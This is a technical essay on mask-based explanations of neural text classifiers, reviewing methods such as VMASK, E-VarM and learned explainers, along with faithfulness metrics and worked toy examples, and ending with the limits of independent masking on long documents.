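# Word and Sentence Masks as Explanations of Neural Text Classifiers, and the Limits of Independent Masking on Long Documents

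## How a mask explains a text classifier

A text classifier assigns texts to a fixed set of categories, such as favourable and unfavourable for film reviews, or topics for news items. Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers using millions of learned numerical weights. Inspecting those weights reveals almost nothing about why a particular review was classified as favourable. One way to explain an answer is with a *mask*, a list of numbers, one for each piece of the text, in which a 1 keeps the piece and a 0 hides it. If the classifier gives the same answer from the kept pieces alone, it may have based its original answer on them.

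The kept pieces together form a *rationale*. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) requires a rationale to consist of short, coherent stretches of text and to be enough to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. In its example, a beer review with five stars for looks, the rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) instead selects whole paragraphs from cases before the European Court of Human Rights. In these cases, a paragraph on a beating by police officers points to the article against torture, while one on the applicant's year of birth supports no complaint. A *unit* is the piece of text that the mask keeps or hides, which can be a word, a sentence or a paragraph.

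### From words to probabilities

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each word with a list of numbers called the word's *embedding*. In *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Chen and Ji (2020) used ready-made embeddings of 300 numbers per word for two of their three networks. Later layers combine the embeddings into a summary of the text, and the last layer turns that summary into a probability for each category. The network predicts the category with the highest probability.

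Chen and Ji place their mask between the embeddings and everything that follows. If $x_t$ is the embedding of the word at position $t$ and $R_t$ is its mask value, the rest of the network receives

$$Z_t = R_t \cdot x_t .$$

A value of 1 leaves the embedding unchanged, while a value of 0 turns all its numbers into zeros, so the later layers receive no information from that position. The same multiplication works for larger units. The network of Chalkidis and colleagues condenses each paragraph into a single list of numbers and multiplies that list by 0 or 1. In *Interpretable Research Replication Prediction via Variational Contextual Consistency Sentence Masking*, Luo, Meng and colleagues (2022) join the embeddings of all the words in a sentence and keep or zero them together. Their classifier uses the text of a research paper to predict whether an independent replication would confirm its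 result.

Zeros are not the only way to hide a unit. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, mix each embedding with an uninformative substitute $b$:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda \cdot x + (1-\lambda)\cdot b ,$$

where each mask value $\lambda_i$ may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For $b$ they take padding tokens, the filler symbols that bring short texts up to a standard length and that a network learns to ignore.

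### One review worked by hand

Take a review of thirteen words: "The plot is thin. The acting is superb. I saw it on Friday." Suppose that a toy classifier has embeddings of only two numbers, the first for favourable evidence and the second for unfavourable. Let "plot" be (0, 0.5), "thin" (0, 1), "acting" (0.5, 0) and "superb" (3, 0), with (0, 0) for the other nine words. The classifier adds up the embeddings, which gives (3.5, 1.5), and converts the two totals into probabilities:

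$$p(\text{favourable}) = \frac{e^{3.5}}{e^{3.5}+e^{1.5}} \approx 0.88 .$$

A word mask for this review has thirteen numbers. The mask 0000 0101 00000 keeps only "acting" and "superb", which changes the totals to (3.5, 0) and raises the probability to 0.97. A sentence mask has three numbers. The mask 010 keeps only the middle sentence and also gives 0.97, since "the" and "is" carry no evidence here. A person reading the explanation sees "acting superb" with the word mask and "The acting is superb" with the sentence mask.

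Unlike a real network, the toy classifier has each word add the same evidence regardless of the words next to it. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that in a real network the effect of "good" changes when "not" comes before it, and they want the rationale to include such context. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a mask that keeps "life affirming" but hides the "not" in front of it, so the reader sees the opposite of what the reviewer meant.

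### Masks made after training and masks built in

An explanation is *post hoc* when somebody produces it for a classifier that is already finished. Brinner and Zarrieß's method works this way. It takes one text and one category $c$ and adjusts the mask step by step to minimise

$$-\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x},c)+\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}^{c},c)+\Omega_\lambda+\Omega_\sigma .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly the classifier assigns its input to category $c$. The first term rewards a kept part that scores high for that category, and the second penalises a hidden part, $\tilde{x}^{c}$, that would still score high. The other two terms favour masks that are small and keep neighbouring words together. The classifier's weights do not change. The search is slow and can take two to three minutes for one text with BERT, a widely used pre-trained language network. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers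 in Neural Models?* (2020), Nicola De Cao and colleagues avoid a new search for each text by training a small additional model that uses the trained classifier's internal layers to select which words to drop.

A *built-in* mask is part of the classifier from the start. Lei and colleagues train two networks together, a generator that selects words and an encoder that predicts from the selected words alone. The generator has no labels for which words are right, so it learns from the encoder's errors and a penalty on long or broken-up selections. Chen and Ji add a mask layer to an otherwise ordinary classifier and train the two jointly. Luo and colleagues adapt that design to sentences.

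If a built-in mask passes only the selected words to the predicting network, no other word can enter that network's calculation, so DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, regard such rationales as faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that inherent interpretability is a claim that researchers should test as they would any post-hoc method. Their caution seems right for two reasons. First, the selecting network may have read the entire text before choosing, so hidden words can still influence the choice. Second, some built-in masks do not fully hide words after training. Chen and Ji's network samples zeros and ones during training, but afterwards it multiplies each embedding by the word's probability of being kept, so even a low-ranking word gets through in weakened form.

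### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that earlier work often conflated. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a sensible-looking explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome for that judge.

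Jacovi and Goldberg use a second thought experiment to show why user studies cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection with the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility and should play no part in a test of faithfulness.

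Even faithfulness can mean more than one thing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) observe in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a rationale does not come with an account of how to interpret it. It may mean that the prediction depends on the selected units, or that those units are enough to support the prediction.

### How researchers score a rationale

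DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, has a measure for both readings. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted category on the full text $x$, let $r$ be the rationale, and let $x\setminus r$ be the text without it. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x)-p(x\setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x)-p(r).$$

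A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it hurts the prediction, and *low* sufficiency, because keeping only the rationale barely lowers the predicted probability. In the worked review, removing the rationale "acting superb" leaves totals of (0, 1.5) and a probability of 0.18, so comprehensiveness is 0.88 − 0.18 = 0.70. Sufficiency is 0.88 − 0.97 = −0.09. It is negative because keeping only the rationale removes the complaint about the plot, so the toy classifier's probability rises.

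Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of rationales in opposite orders. The measures can disagree when a text repeats itself. If a review calls the film superb in its first and last lines, a rationale containing only the first line is sufficient, but removing it leaves the last line in place, so the probability may hardly change.

Both formulas need a fixed rationale. Many methods instead rank all the units by importance, and for a ranking the usual score is the *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, devised it for images. They overwrote the most important region of a picture with random pixels, then the next, and recorded the fall in the classifier's score at each step:

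$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} p(x)-p(x^{(k)})\Big\rangle ,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ removals and the angle brackets stand for the average over all inputs. A higher value means that the ranking put influential regions first.

Researchers working on text use the name AOPC for several different calculations. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and average the falls in probability. Chen and Ji remove the top five words in a single step, and Luo and colleagues do the same with a larger number of words or sentences. With one step, AOPC is comprehensiveness averaged over documents. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) reports the score twice, once with the top words deleted and once with padding in their place, because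 the two can give different results. In the worked review, with "superb" ranked first and "acting" second, the probability falls by 0.61 after one removal and by 0.70 after two. Samek and colleagues' formula gives an AOPC of 0.44 for this review and the single-step version gives 0.70, so AOPC values from different papers are not on a common scale.

*Post-hoc accuracy* comes from Jianbo Chen and colleagues' *Learning to Explain* (2018). It is the share of documents whose predicted label stays the same when the classifier sees only the top $k$ units:

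$$A(k)=\frac{\#\{\,i : \hat{y}_i^{(k)}=\hat{y}_i\,\}}{N} .$$

The numerator counts the documents for which the label from the top $k$ units, $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$, equals the label from the full text, $\hat{y}_i$, and $N$ is the number of documents in the collection. The measure uses the classifier's own label for the full text, not the true label, so a wrong label that stays the same counts as a success. Despite its name, the measure also applies to built-in masks.

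The remaining scores measure plausibility by comparing the rationale with what people marked. *Token F1* is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of selected tokens that people also marked and recall $R$ is the share of marked tokens that the method selected. *Intersection over union*, or IoU, compares two unbroken stretches of text by dividing the number of tokens they share by the number they cover together. DeYoung and colleagues count a match when the IoU exceeds 0.5, and the *IoU F1* is the F1 score over these matches. Suppose a person marks "acting is superb" in the worked review. The word mask has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its token F1 is 0.80, but its IoU F1 is zero because each of its isolated words covers only a third of the marked phrase. The sentence mask has a token F1 of 0.86 and an IoU of 3/4, which is a match.

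Which words people mark depends on their instructions. Brinner and Zarrieß report that the original annotations in a standard set of film reviews cover 7.2 per cent of the words, while the more exhaustive annotations that DeYoung and colleagues collected cover 31.4 per cent.

### What changes with length

Researchers developed most of these ideas on short texts. The seven datasets in Chen and Ji's study have average lengths between 10 and 268 words. Luo and colleagues designed sentence masks for much longer documents.

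| Texts | Average length | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 10 words | Chen and Ji |
| News items | 32 words | Chen and Ji |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 268 words | Chen and Ji |
| European human-rights cases (training set) | 2,421 tokens | Luo and colleagues |
| Reports of clinical trials | 4,761 tokens | DeYoung and colleagues |
| Social-science research papers | about 10,000 words | Luo and colleagues |

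When Luo and colleagues compare methods, they take the top 500 words from a word mask and the top 20 sentences from a sentence mask. At roughly 25 words per sentence, both selections contain the same amount of text, about 5 per cent of a research paper and a fifth of an average human-rights case. The 20 sentences, which fill about a page, are much easier for a reader to understand. If the 500 words are spread evenly over the 400 sentences of a paper, there is little more than one per sentence, and a single word such as "significant" or "participants" does not show which test or experiment the classifier relied on. Luo and colleagues describe the highlighted words in one of their papers as "not so readable", though this is their impression of a single example.

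Experiments with readers exist only for much shorter texts, and their results differ. In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022), thirty students guessed the verdict of film reviews from ten key words each. They were right 83 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the method that chose the words, excluding the 8 to 19 per cent of cases in which a student could not decide. Shen and colleagues' readers did much worse. Shown a tenth of the words of a film review, they guessed correctly 61 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for readers who saw randomly chosen words, and accuracy began to level off only when about 40 per cent of the text was visible. Film reviews also suit word masks better than research papers do, because a word like "superb" reveals the verdict by itself, while few words in a research paper are that informative.

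Sentences are easier to read than words, but masking sentences instead leaves open whether the mask should decide on each unit separately or consider what it does with the rest. Chen and Ji's mask decides on each word without regard to which others it keeps. Jacovi and Goldberg find a similar assumption behind importance scores in general, that different parts of a text contribute independently, and they decline to endorse it. Luo and colleagues suspect that this assumption is especially harmful in long documents, where two sentences may report the same finding and a mask that judges them one at a time has no way to keep just one.

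## Learning a separate mask for each word

Chen and Ji call their jointly trained mask layer the *variational word mask*, or VMASK. The training data has no labels marking which words matter. "Variational" means that the training maximises a bound on a quantity that is too hard to calculate directly.

### From an embedding to a chance of being kept

A one-layer network reads the embedding $x_t$ of a single word and outputs the chance $p_t$ that the mask keeps it. During training the mask value $R_t$ is a random draw, 1 with probability $p_t$ and 0 otherwise. The probability of a whole mask is the product of the separate probabilities:

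$$q(R\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} q(R_t\mid x_t).$$

Statisticians call this a mean-field approximation, and it saves a great deal of computation. The thirteen-word review from earlier has $2^{13}$ possible masks, so an unrestricted distribution over them would need 8,191 numbers, while the product needs only thirteen. However, the product does not allow the draw for one word to depend on the draw for another.

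The second restriction in the formula is that each chance depends on only one embedding. A mask of this kind is *context-free*. If a network instead computes each chance from the whole text but still draws the values separately, the mask is *context-conditioned*. VMASK is context-free, so a word gets the same chance wherever it occurs. For example, if "thin" has a chance of 0.8 in "the plot is thin", it also has a chance of 0.8 in "a thin man opens the door".

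Chen and Ji deliberately tie the mask to the vocabulary so that a word's chance of being kept can serve as its importance for the whole task. They trained an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, on Yelp reviews. The ten highest-scoring words all express sentiment and score above 0.8. They include rare words such as "funnest" and "craveable", while the ten most frequent words score around 0.5. Across three networks and seven datasets, the correlation between a word's frequency and its importance stays between −0.08 and 0.03, so the mask does not simply give common words higher scores.

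This kind of dictionary describes the task well, but it is the same for every review. In *Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer*, Sekhon, Chen and colleagues (2023), a team that includes both of VMASK's inventors, object that VMASK selects words "unilaterally". Their example is "different", which reveals little by itself but is part of the praise in "refreshingly different".

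### The information bottleneck

To train the mask, Chen and Ji need a goal that rewards hiding words without losing the label. They take it from the *information bottleneck*, a principle for compressing data while keeping what predicts some target. Let $X$ be the text, $Y$ its label and $Z$ the masked text. The goal is

$$\max\; I(Z;Y)-\beta\, I(Z;X).$$

Here $I$ is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards a masked text that predicts the label. The second penalizes the information the masked text keeps about the original, and $\beta$ controls the strength of this penalty.

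Neither term is computable as it stands. The first equals

$$I(Z;Y)=\sum_{y,z} q(y,z)\log q(y\mid z)+H(Y),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the *entropy* of the labels, a measure of how uncertain they are before anyone reads a text. Calculating $q(y\mid z)$ exactly would mean considering every text that could have produced the masked text $z$. Chen and Ji put the classifier's probability $p(y\mid z)$ in its place. The average error from this swap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. So the swap can only lower the result:

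$$I(Z;Y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid z)\big]+H(Y).$$

The labels come with the data, so $H(Y)$ is a constant. The remaining objective is the usual one for training a classifier, to assign high probability to the correct label, except that the input text is masked.

The second term has a similar obstacle. It requires $q(z)$, the overall probability of each masked text across all documents. Chen and Ji replace it with a distribution $p_0(z)$ that they fix in advance, called the *prior*. This time the swap can only raise the result:

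$$I(Z;X)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)\big].$$

A lower bound on the reward minus an upper bound on the penalty is a lower bound on the objective, and training increases this bound.

One step remains, and it matters more than its brief treatment suggests. Chen and Ji rewrite the charge as a divergence between distributions over *masks*, $\mathrm{KL}(q(R\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(R))$, although the bound concerns masked *texts*. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, work through the same step for a related mask. If $\theta_j$ is the chance of keeping unit $j$ and $\pi$ is the prior chance, they find

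$$\mathrm{KL}(z_j)=\mathrm{KL}(m_j)-\theta_j\log p(x),$$

with the divergence for the masked text on the left and the divergence for the mask value $m_j$ on the right. They argue that the last part averages out to $\pi H(X)$, a constant, and drop it.

The dropped part is constant only if the average chance of keeping a unit equals $\pi$, which training encourages but does not guarantee. Otherwise it grows with the share of the text that the mask keeps. Dropping it therefore removes the direct penalty for showing text and leaves a penalty for departing from the prior. Paranjape and colleagues point out that a mask of all ones hides nothing, even though it does not depend on the text. They set the prior below 0.5 to penalize keeping most of the text, whereas Chen and Ji set it to 0.5.

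### What a prior of 0.5 penalises

Chen and Ji's reason for 0.5 is neutrality, since each word starts with no preference for being kept or hidden. With this prior the divergence is a constant minus the entropy of the mask, and the training goal becomes

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid R,x)\big]+\beta\, H(R\mid x).$$

Entropy is highest when every mask probability is 0.5 and falls symmetrically as the probabilities move toward 0 or 1. The table gives the penalty for one word, in natural-log units, under priors of 0.5 and 0.1.

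| Chance of keeping the word | Charge, prior 0.5 | Charge, prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 1.76 |

With a prior of 0.5, the penalty for almost certainly keeping a word is the same as for almost certainly hiding it. This training term penalises certainty, regardless of how many words the mask keeps. Ge, Hu and colleagues (2022) keep the 0.5 prior in *E-VarM*, a later extension of VMASK, and state that the term makes masks sparse, with more zeros, but the formula does not support that. Sekhon and colleagues also use a 0.5 prior, for links between pairs of words, and add a separate penalty to limit the number of links.

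A little calculus shows where the chances end up. Let $g$ be the average gain in the log-probability of the correct label when the classifier sees a word rather than a zero in its place. If training could set the word's chance $p$ freely, it would maximise $p\,g+\beta H(p)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/\beta}} .$$

A useless word has $g=0$ and keeps a score of 0.5, whatever the value of $\beta$. A word scores below 0.5 only if it misleads the classifier on average. This matches the Yelp result, where frequent words score around 0.5 and sentiment words score above 0.8. A score of 0.8 corresponds to a gain of about 1.4 times $\beta$.

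In the toy review, suppose the correct label is "favourable" and the other words stay visible. Unmasking "superb" raises the log-probability of that label by 1.19, "acting" raises it by 0.07, "thin" lowers it by 0.08 and "Friday" has no effect. With $\beta=1$, the best chances of keeping these words are 0.77, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.50, respectively. With $\beta=0.1$, they are almost 1, 0.68, 0.31 and 0.50. Over a full training set, "thin" would also help predict some unfavourable reviews, so its chance would probably end above 0.5. The real chances are also more constrained, because one small network produces all of them and must give similar values to similar embeddings.

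A mask value of 0.5 therefore means that no use for the word was found during training, not that the word is half important. There is no natural cut-off for turning the chances into a rationale, so a reader has to choose how many top-ranked words to look at. The entropy reward can also be too strong early in training, when the classifier has learned little and no word yet shows a gain. All the chances may then settle at 0.5, a failure called posterior collapse. To avoid this, Chen and Ji phase in the reward.

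### Sampling zeros and ones

Training a neural network involves calculating how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusting the weights by small amounts. A random draw of 0 or 1 breaks this calculation, because a slight change in the probability of a 1 for a word usually leaves the draw unchanged and occasionally flips it.

Lei and colleagues' generator learns by trial and error instead, making a selection more likely when the encoder does well with it. Paranjape and colleagues tried this approach and found it unstable. Like Chen and Ji, they use the *Gumbel-softmax*. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) introduced this method as a smooth substitute for a random choice among categories.

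The method first moves the randomness out of the choice. For the two options "hide" and "keep", draw two random numbers $s_0$ and $s_1$, each by taking a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computing $-\log(-\log u)$. Add $s_0$ to $\log(1-p)$ and $s_1$ to $\log p$, and choose the option with the larger sum. This produces "keep" with probability exactly $p$. Next, replace the abrupt choice of the larger sum with a gradual one:

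$$R=\frac{e^{(\log p+s_1)/\tau}}{e^{(\log p+s_1)/\tau}+e^{(\log(1-p)+s_0)/\tau}} .$$

The result changes smoothly with $p$, so training can adjust $p$. The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how close the result comes to 0 or 1. For a word with $p=0.8$ and draws with $s_1-s_0=-0.5$, the result is 0.9999 at a temperature of 0.1, 0.71 at a temperature of 1, and 0.52 at a temperature of 10.

Jang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature brings the samples closer to 0 or 1 but makes the calculated adjustments vary more from draw to draw. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes this as low bias and high variance. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it to a small value above zero. In their tests on images of handwritten digits, the method beat the other ways of training through zero-or-one draws, including trial and error.

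At a temperature above zero, the mask seldom hides a word completely, even during training. Paranjape and colleagues fix the temperature at 0.7. By the formula above, nearly two thirds of the samples for a word with $p=0.5$ then fall between 0.1 and 0.9. Jang and colleagues also offer a "straight-through" variant, which rounds the sample to 0 or 1 before the network uses it and uses the unrounded value only to calculate adjustments.

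### What the finished classifier sees

After training, the network scales each word's embedding by the probability of keeping that word instead of drawing a random mask, so it still receives every word. Chen and Ji compare VMASK with *dropout*, a standard technique that randomly blanks out parts of the input during training so that a network does not rely too much on any one of them. VMASK differs from ordinary word dropout in giving each word its own rate instead of using the same rate for all words.

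The comparison is apt, and it also shows the weakness of VMASK as an explanation. A word with a chance of 0.5 has its embedding halved, which loses no information because any later layer could double the numbers again. In the toy review with $\beta=1$, scaling all the words by their chances gives a probability of 0.86, against 0.88 for the unmasked text, and the complaint about the plot still counts against the film. The chances measure how strongly the layer amplifies one word relative to another, but they do not identify a set of words as the only ones the prediction used.

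### Results on seven datasets

Chen and Ji tested three networks: an LSTM, BERT, and a convolutional network (CNN), which detects informative phrases of three to five words. The seven datasets cover film and business reviews, news topics, question types, and subjective versus objective sentences. VMASK raised accuracy over the plain classifier in all 21 combinations of network and dataset. For BERT on IMDB film reviews, accuracy rose from 91.80 to 93.04 per cent, or about 310 more correct answers among 25,000 reviews. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, BERT's accuracy rose only from 92.25 to 92.26 per cent, and its gain on the question dataset was only three questions out of 500. Chen and Ji report one figure per combination, with no spread over repeated training runs, so the consistent gains across combinations are better evidence than any single gain.

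To compute AOPC, they explained both the plain and the VMASK classifier with the same outside tools, mainly LIME, instead of using the mask's own ranking. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a weighted sum to the changes in the prediction. They then deleted LIME's top five words and measured the average fall in probability. For BERT on SST-2, this fall grew from 35.89 percentage points with the plain classifier to 46.87 with VMASK, the largest gain with LIME. On IMDB the score rose from 10.63 to 12.64, and for the CNN on the question dataset it fell slightly. A higher score here means that VMASK training produced a classifier whose predictions depend more on a few words that LIME can find. This may well make the classifier easier to explain, but the score doesn't measure whether the mask is right.

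The SST-2 gain also disappeared when Sekhon and colleagues compared BERT with and without VMASK again. They got 43.96 without the mask and 41.60 with it. They averaged over one to ten deletions and used different test samples, which may explain part of the change in level but does not obviously explain the change in direction. They also tested two relatives of BERT, RoBERTa and distilBERT. Across the three networks and six datasets, the LIME score is lower with VMASK in 13 of 18 cases. Their LSTM figures do favour VMASK, but they are identical to those from 2020 and so add no new evidence. Sekhon and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned VMASK less carefully, though VMASK's inventors were among them, which makes serious mishandling unlikely. It looks doubtful that VMASK helps BERT-like networks.

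Post-hoc accuracy tests the mask's own ranking of words. Chen and Ji gave each classifier only the words the mask was most likely to keep. For the CNN and the LSTM, two words were enough to preserve about 80 per cent of the predictions, even on IMDB's long reviews. That is impressive, although four of the seven datasets have only two categories, so a random guess would match the classifier's prediction about half the time.

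BERT's post-hoc accuracy was lower, and on IMDB and the five-category film reviews it caught up only slowly as more words became visible. Chen and Ji think this is probably because BERT uses a wider context. If so, the ranking fails where the classifier combines words, which would be direct evidence against context-free masks. But BERT was trained on complete sentences, so two isolated words may just be an unusual input for it. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

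### Adding the hidden layers

Ge and colleagues trace VMASK's weakness to the word embeddings, which contain little information about the task. BERT has twelve layers above its embeddings, and each layer recomputes every word's vector using the other words in the text. Ge and colleagues' method, E-VarM, first runs the text through BERT and joins the outputs of all the layers. A small network called a gate uses these outputs to compute the probability of keeping each word. The resulting mask multiplies the original embeddings, and BERT predicts from the masked embeddings.

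This makes the mask depend on context. The probability of keeping "good" can differ between "good" and "not good", because the layers' output for "good" reflects the "not". The draws are still separate, and the prior is still a product of independent 0.5 probabilities. The gate's probabilities can reflect the presence of two similar sentences in a text, but the draw for one sentence still cannot depend on the draw for the other.

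E-VarM has a second training stage, unrelated to word selection, that adjusts BERT so that its internal representations are similar for texts in the same category and dissimilar for texts in different ones. Ge and colleagues also trained a version without this stage. The clearest comparison comes from three tasks that depend on how words relate: whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

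| Accuracy (%) | QNLI | QQP | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 87.07 | 90.17 | 82.45 |
| VMASK | 85.03 | 86.04 | 79.41 |
| E-VarM, mask only | 86.00 | 87.21 | 80.19 |
| E-VarM, both stages | 87.94 | 91.08 | 83.99 |

VMASK lowers scores on these three datasets by two to four points. That is plausible, since a list of important words can't determine whether a sentence is grammatical. Giving the mask access to context recovers about half of the loss on QNLI and little more than a quarter on the other two. The rest of E-VarM's improvement over VMASK, including all of its lead over plain BERT, comes from the second stage. On the remaining seven datasets, the mask-only version scores between 0.03 points below VMASK and 0.83 points above it.

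Ge and colleagues report AOPC only for the complete method, so it is unknown how much of any gain comes from the mask. When they remove up to five words, the score on QNLI rises from 14.09 for VMASK to 21.04, while on IMDB it barely changes, from 13.29 to 13.52. They also varied which layers the gate takes as input. The lowest four work better than the highest four for film reviews, the highest four work better for QNLI, and all twelve together work best in every case. But even the lowest layer mixes information between words, so this experiment compares only different kinds of context. They did not test a gate that takes only the embeddings as input, combined with the second training stage.

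Context helped most on the short texts of CoLA, QQP and QNLI, which average 8, 23 and 40 words, and did little for IMDB, whose texts were the longest in the study. In these datasets, the need for context followed the kind of task rather than the length of the text. A long document whose label depends on comparing passages might therefore behave more like QNLI than like a long film review.

### A separate explainer for a finished classifier

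VMASK and E-VarM both change the classifier they are meant to explain, whereas *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) freezes a trained classifier and trains a second network, the explainer, to produce masks for it. The paper adapts the design from a method for images, in which a mask darkens the irrelevant parts of a picture. For sequences, the explainer outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each token, and the method multiplies the token's embedding by that value. These values are not sampled, so the method does not need the Gumbel-softmax.

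The explainer is an LSTM that reads the sequence in both directions, so each value can depend on all the other tokens and the mask is context-conditioned. It also produces a separate mask for each category, whereas VMASK has a single importance per word for the whole task. Training minimises the sum of four penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_c+\mathcal{L}_e+\mathcal{L}_a+\mathcal{L}_{tv}.$$

The first, $\mathcal{L}_c$, is the classifier's error on the masked sequence. For the second, the method inverts the mask, so that it shows what was hidden, and penalises any confident prediction from that remainder. The third charges for the average mask value and for masks that are too large or too small. Without it, a mask that shows everything would do well on both of the first two penalties, because the classifier would see the full sequence and the remainder would be blank. Berman and colleagues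 write that the second penalty favours hiding everything, but their formula rewards the opposite. The last is

$$\mathcal{L}_{tv}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i |m_i-m_{i+1}|$$

for a sequence of $Z$ tokens, plus the same sum for the masks of the wrong categories. It makes neighbouring values similar, so that the explanation consists of a few continuous stretches. The area term charges directly for visible material, which is the charge that VMASK's objective lacks.

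Berman and colleagues tested the method on DNA, not text. Their classifier assigns a stretch of 1,500 DNA letters, split into 250 tokens of six letters each, to one of 4 superkingdoms, one of 55 phyla and one of 1,878 genera. The accuracies below weight every category equally, however rare.

| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.67% |
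| Masked | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
| Mask inverted | 46.70% | 28.21% | 5.71% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42% | 52.60% | 40.86% |
| Rounded mask inverted | 44.85% | 26.20% | 4.92% |

The masks hide little, which makes the strong results in the first two rows less impressive. The average mask value is 0.73, and 67 per cent of the values exceed 0.5. Rounding the values is a more revealing test because it removes the low-valued third of the tokens completely. Accuracy for genus then falls from 70 to 41 per cent. Either the removed tokens were still contributing, or the gaps disturbed the classifier. To check the second possibility, Berman and colleagues cut the sequences into their kept and hidden stretches and classified each stretch separately. Accuracy was again much higher for the kept stretches, at 36 per cent for genus against 10 per cent for the hidden ones.

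That comparison is uneven, since the kept part is about twice as large as the hidden part. A random mask that keeps two thirds of the tokens would show how much of the advantage comes from size alone, but Berman and colleagues do not report one. The hidden third also contains some evidence, since the superkingdom can be identified from it 45 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing.

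It is unclear whether these results carry over to text. The experiment shows that an explainer can learn to scale the embeddings of a frozen transformer, the family of networks that includes BERT, and that both training and producing masks are fast. Training took under 16 hours, and masks for more than 100,000 sequences took 20 minutes, while LIME needed 26 seconds for each sequence and level of classification. But DNA has no sentences or phrases like "not good", and readers cannot judge whether a highlighted stretch makes sense as a reason. The sequences all have the same length, and the masks tend to favour the same positions in all of them, which Berman and colleagues attribute to how the data were prepared. Based on one example, they call their masks more interpretable than LIME's output, and they leave text to future work.

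## What deciding each unit separately rules out

Most of the methods described so far decide on each unit separately, but they differ widely in how much of the text they use for each decision. Let $x_j$ be unit $j$, $x$ the whole text and $m_j$ the mask value of unit $j$. The probability of a whole mask takes one of three forms.

| Kind of mask | Probability of a whole mask | Example |
|---|---|---|
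| Context-free | $\prod_j q(m_j\mid x_j)$ | VMASK, from Chen and Ji |
| Context-conditioned | $\prod_j q(m_j\mid x)$ | Sentence masks of Paranjape and colleagues |
| Joint | $\prod_j q(m_j\mid x, m_1,\dots,m_{j-1})$ | A second generator from Lei and colleagues |

A *joint* mask is sampled one unit at a time, and the probability of keeping each unit can depend on the earlier decisions. By the chain rule of probability, this procedure can produce any distribution over masks.

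Researchers use "independent" for both context-free and context-conditioned masks. Lei and colleagues call their context-conditioned formula "independent selection", while Luo and colleagues use "independent masking" for VMASK, which is context-free. Luo and colleagues use "context" to mean whether the mask hides other sentences of the same paper, and they want the kept sentences not to repeat each other, which describes a joint mask. But they also write that a sentence's mask value should be related to the sentences around it, which a context-conditioned mask already achieves. If a new mask does better than VMASK, the gain may therefore come from reading the context, coordinating the decisions, or both.

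### Where reading the context is enough

Negation needs only context. A context-conditioned network can give both words a chance of 1 in "not good" and still ignore "not" elsewhere.

Cross-references work the same way. Suppose a research paper contains the sentence "This effect disappeared in the larger sample." The sentence matters a great deal for predicting replication if the effect is the paper's main result, but very little if it is a side check. The sentence that says which it is may be pages earlier. A network that reads both sentences can give each the right chance of being kept, and the two can still be drawn independently. In practice, the network is limited by how much text it can read. Paranjape and colleagues use a version of BERT that reads at most 512 tokens, and for two datasets with longer documents they first cut out the single passage that best matches the question, so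 sentences outside that passage cannot affect any of the chances.

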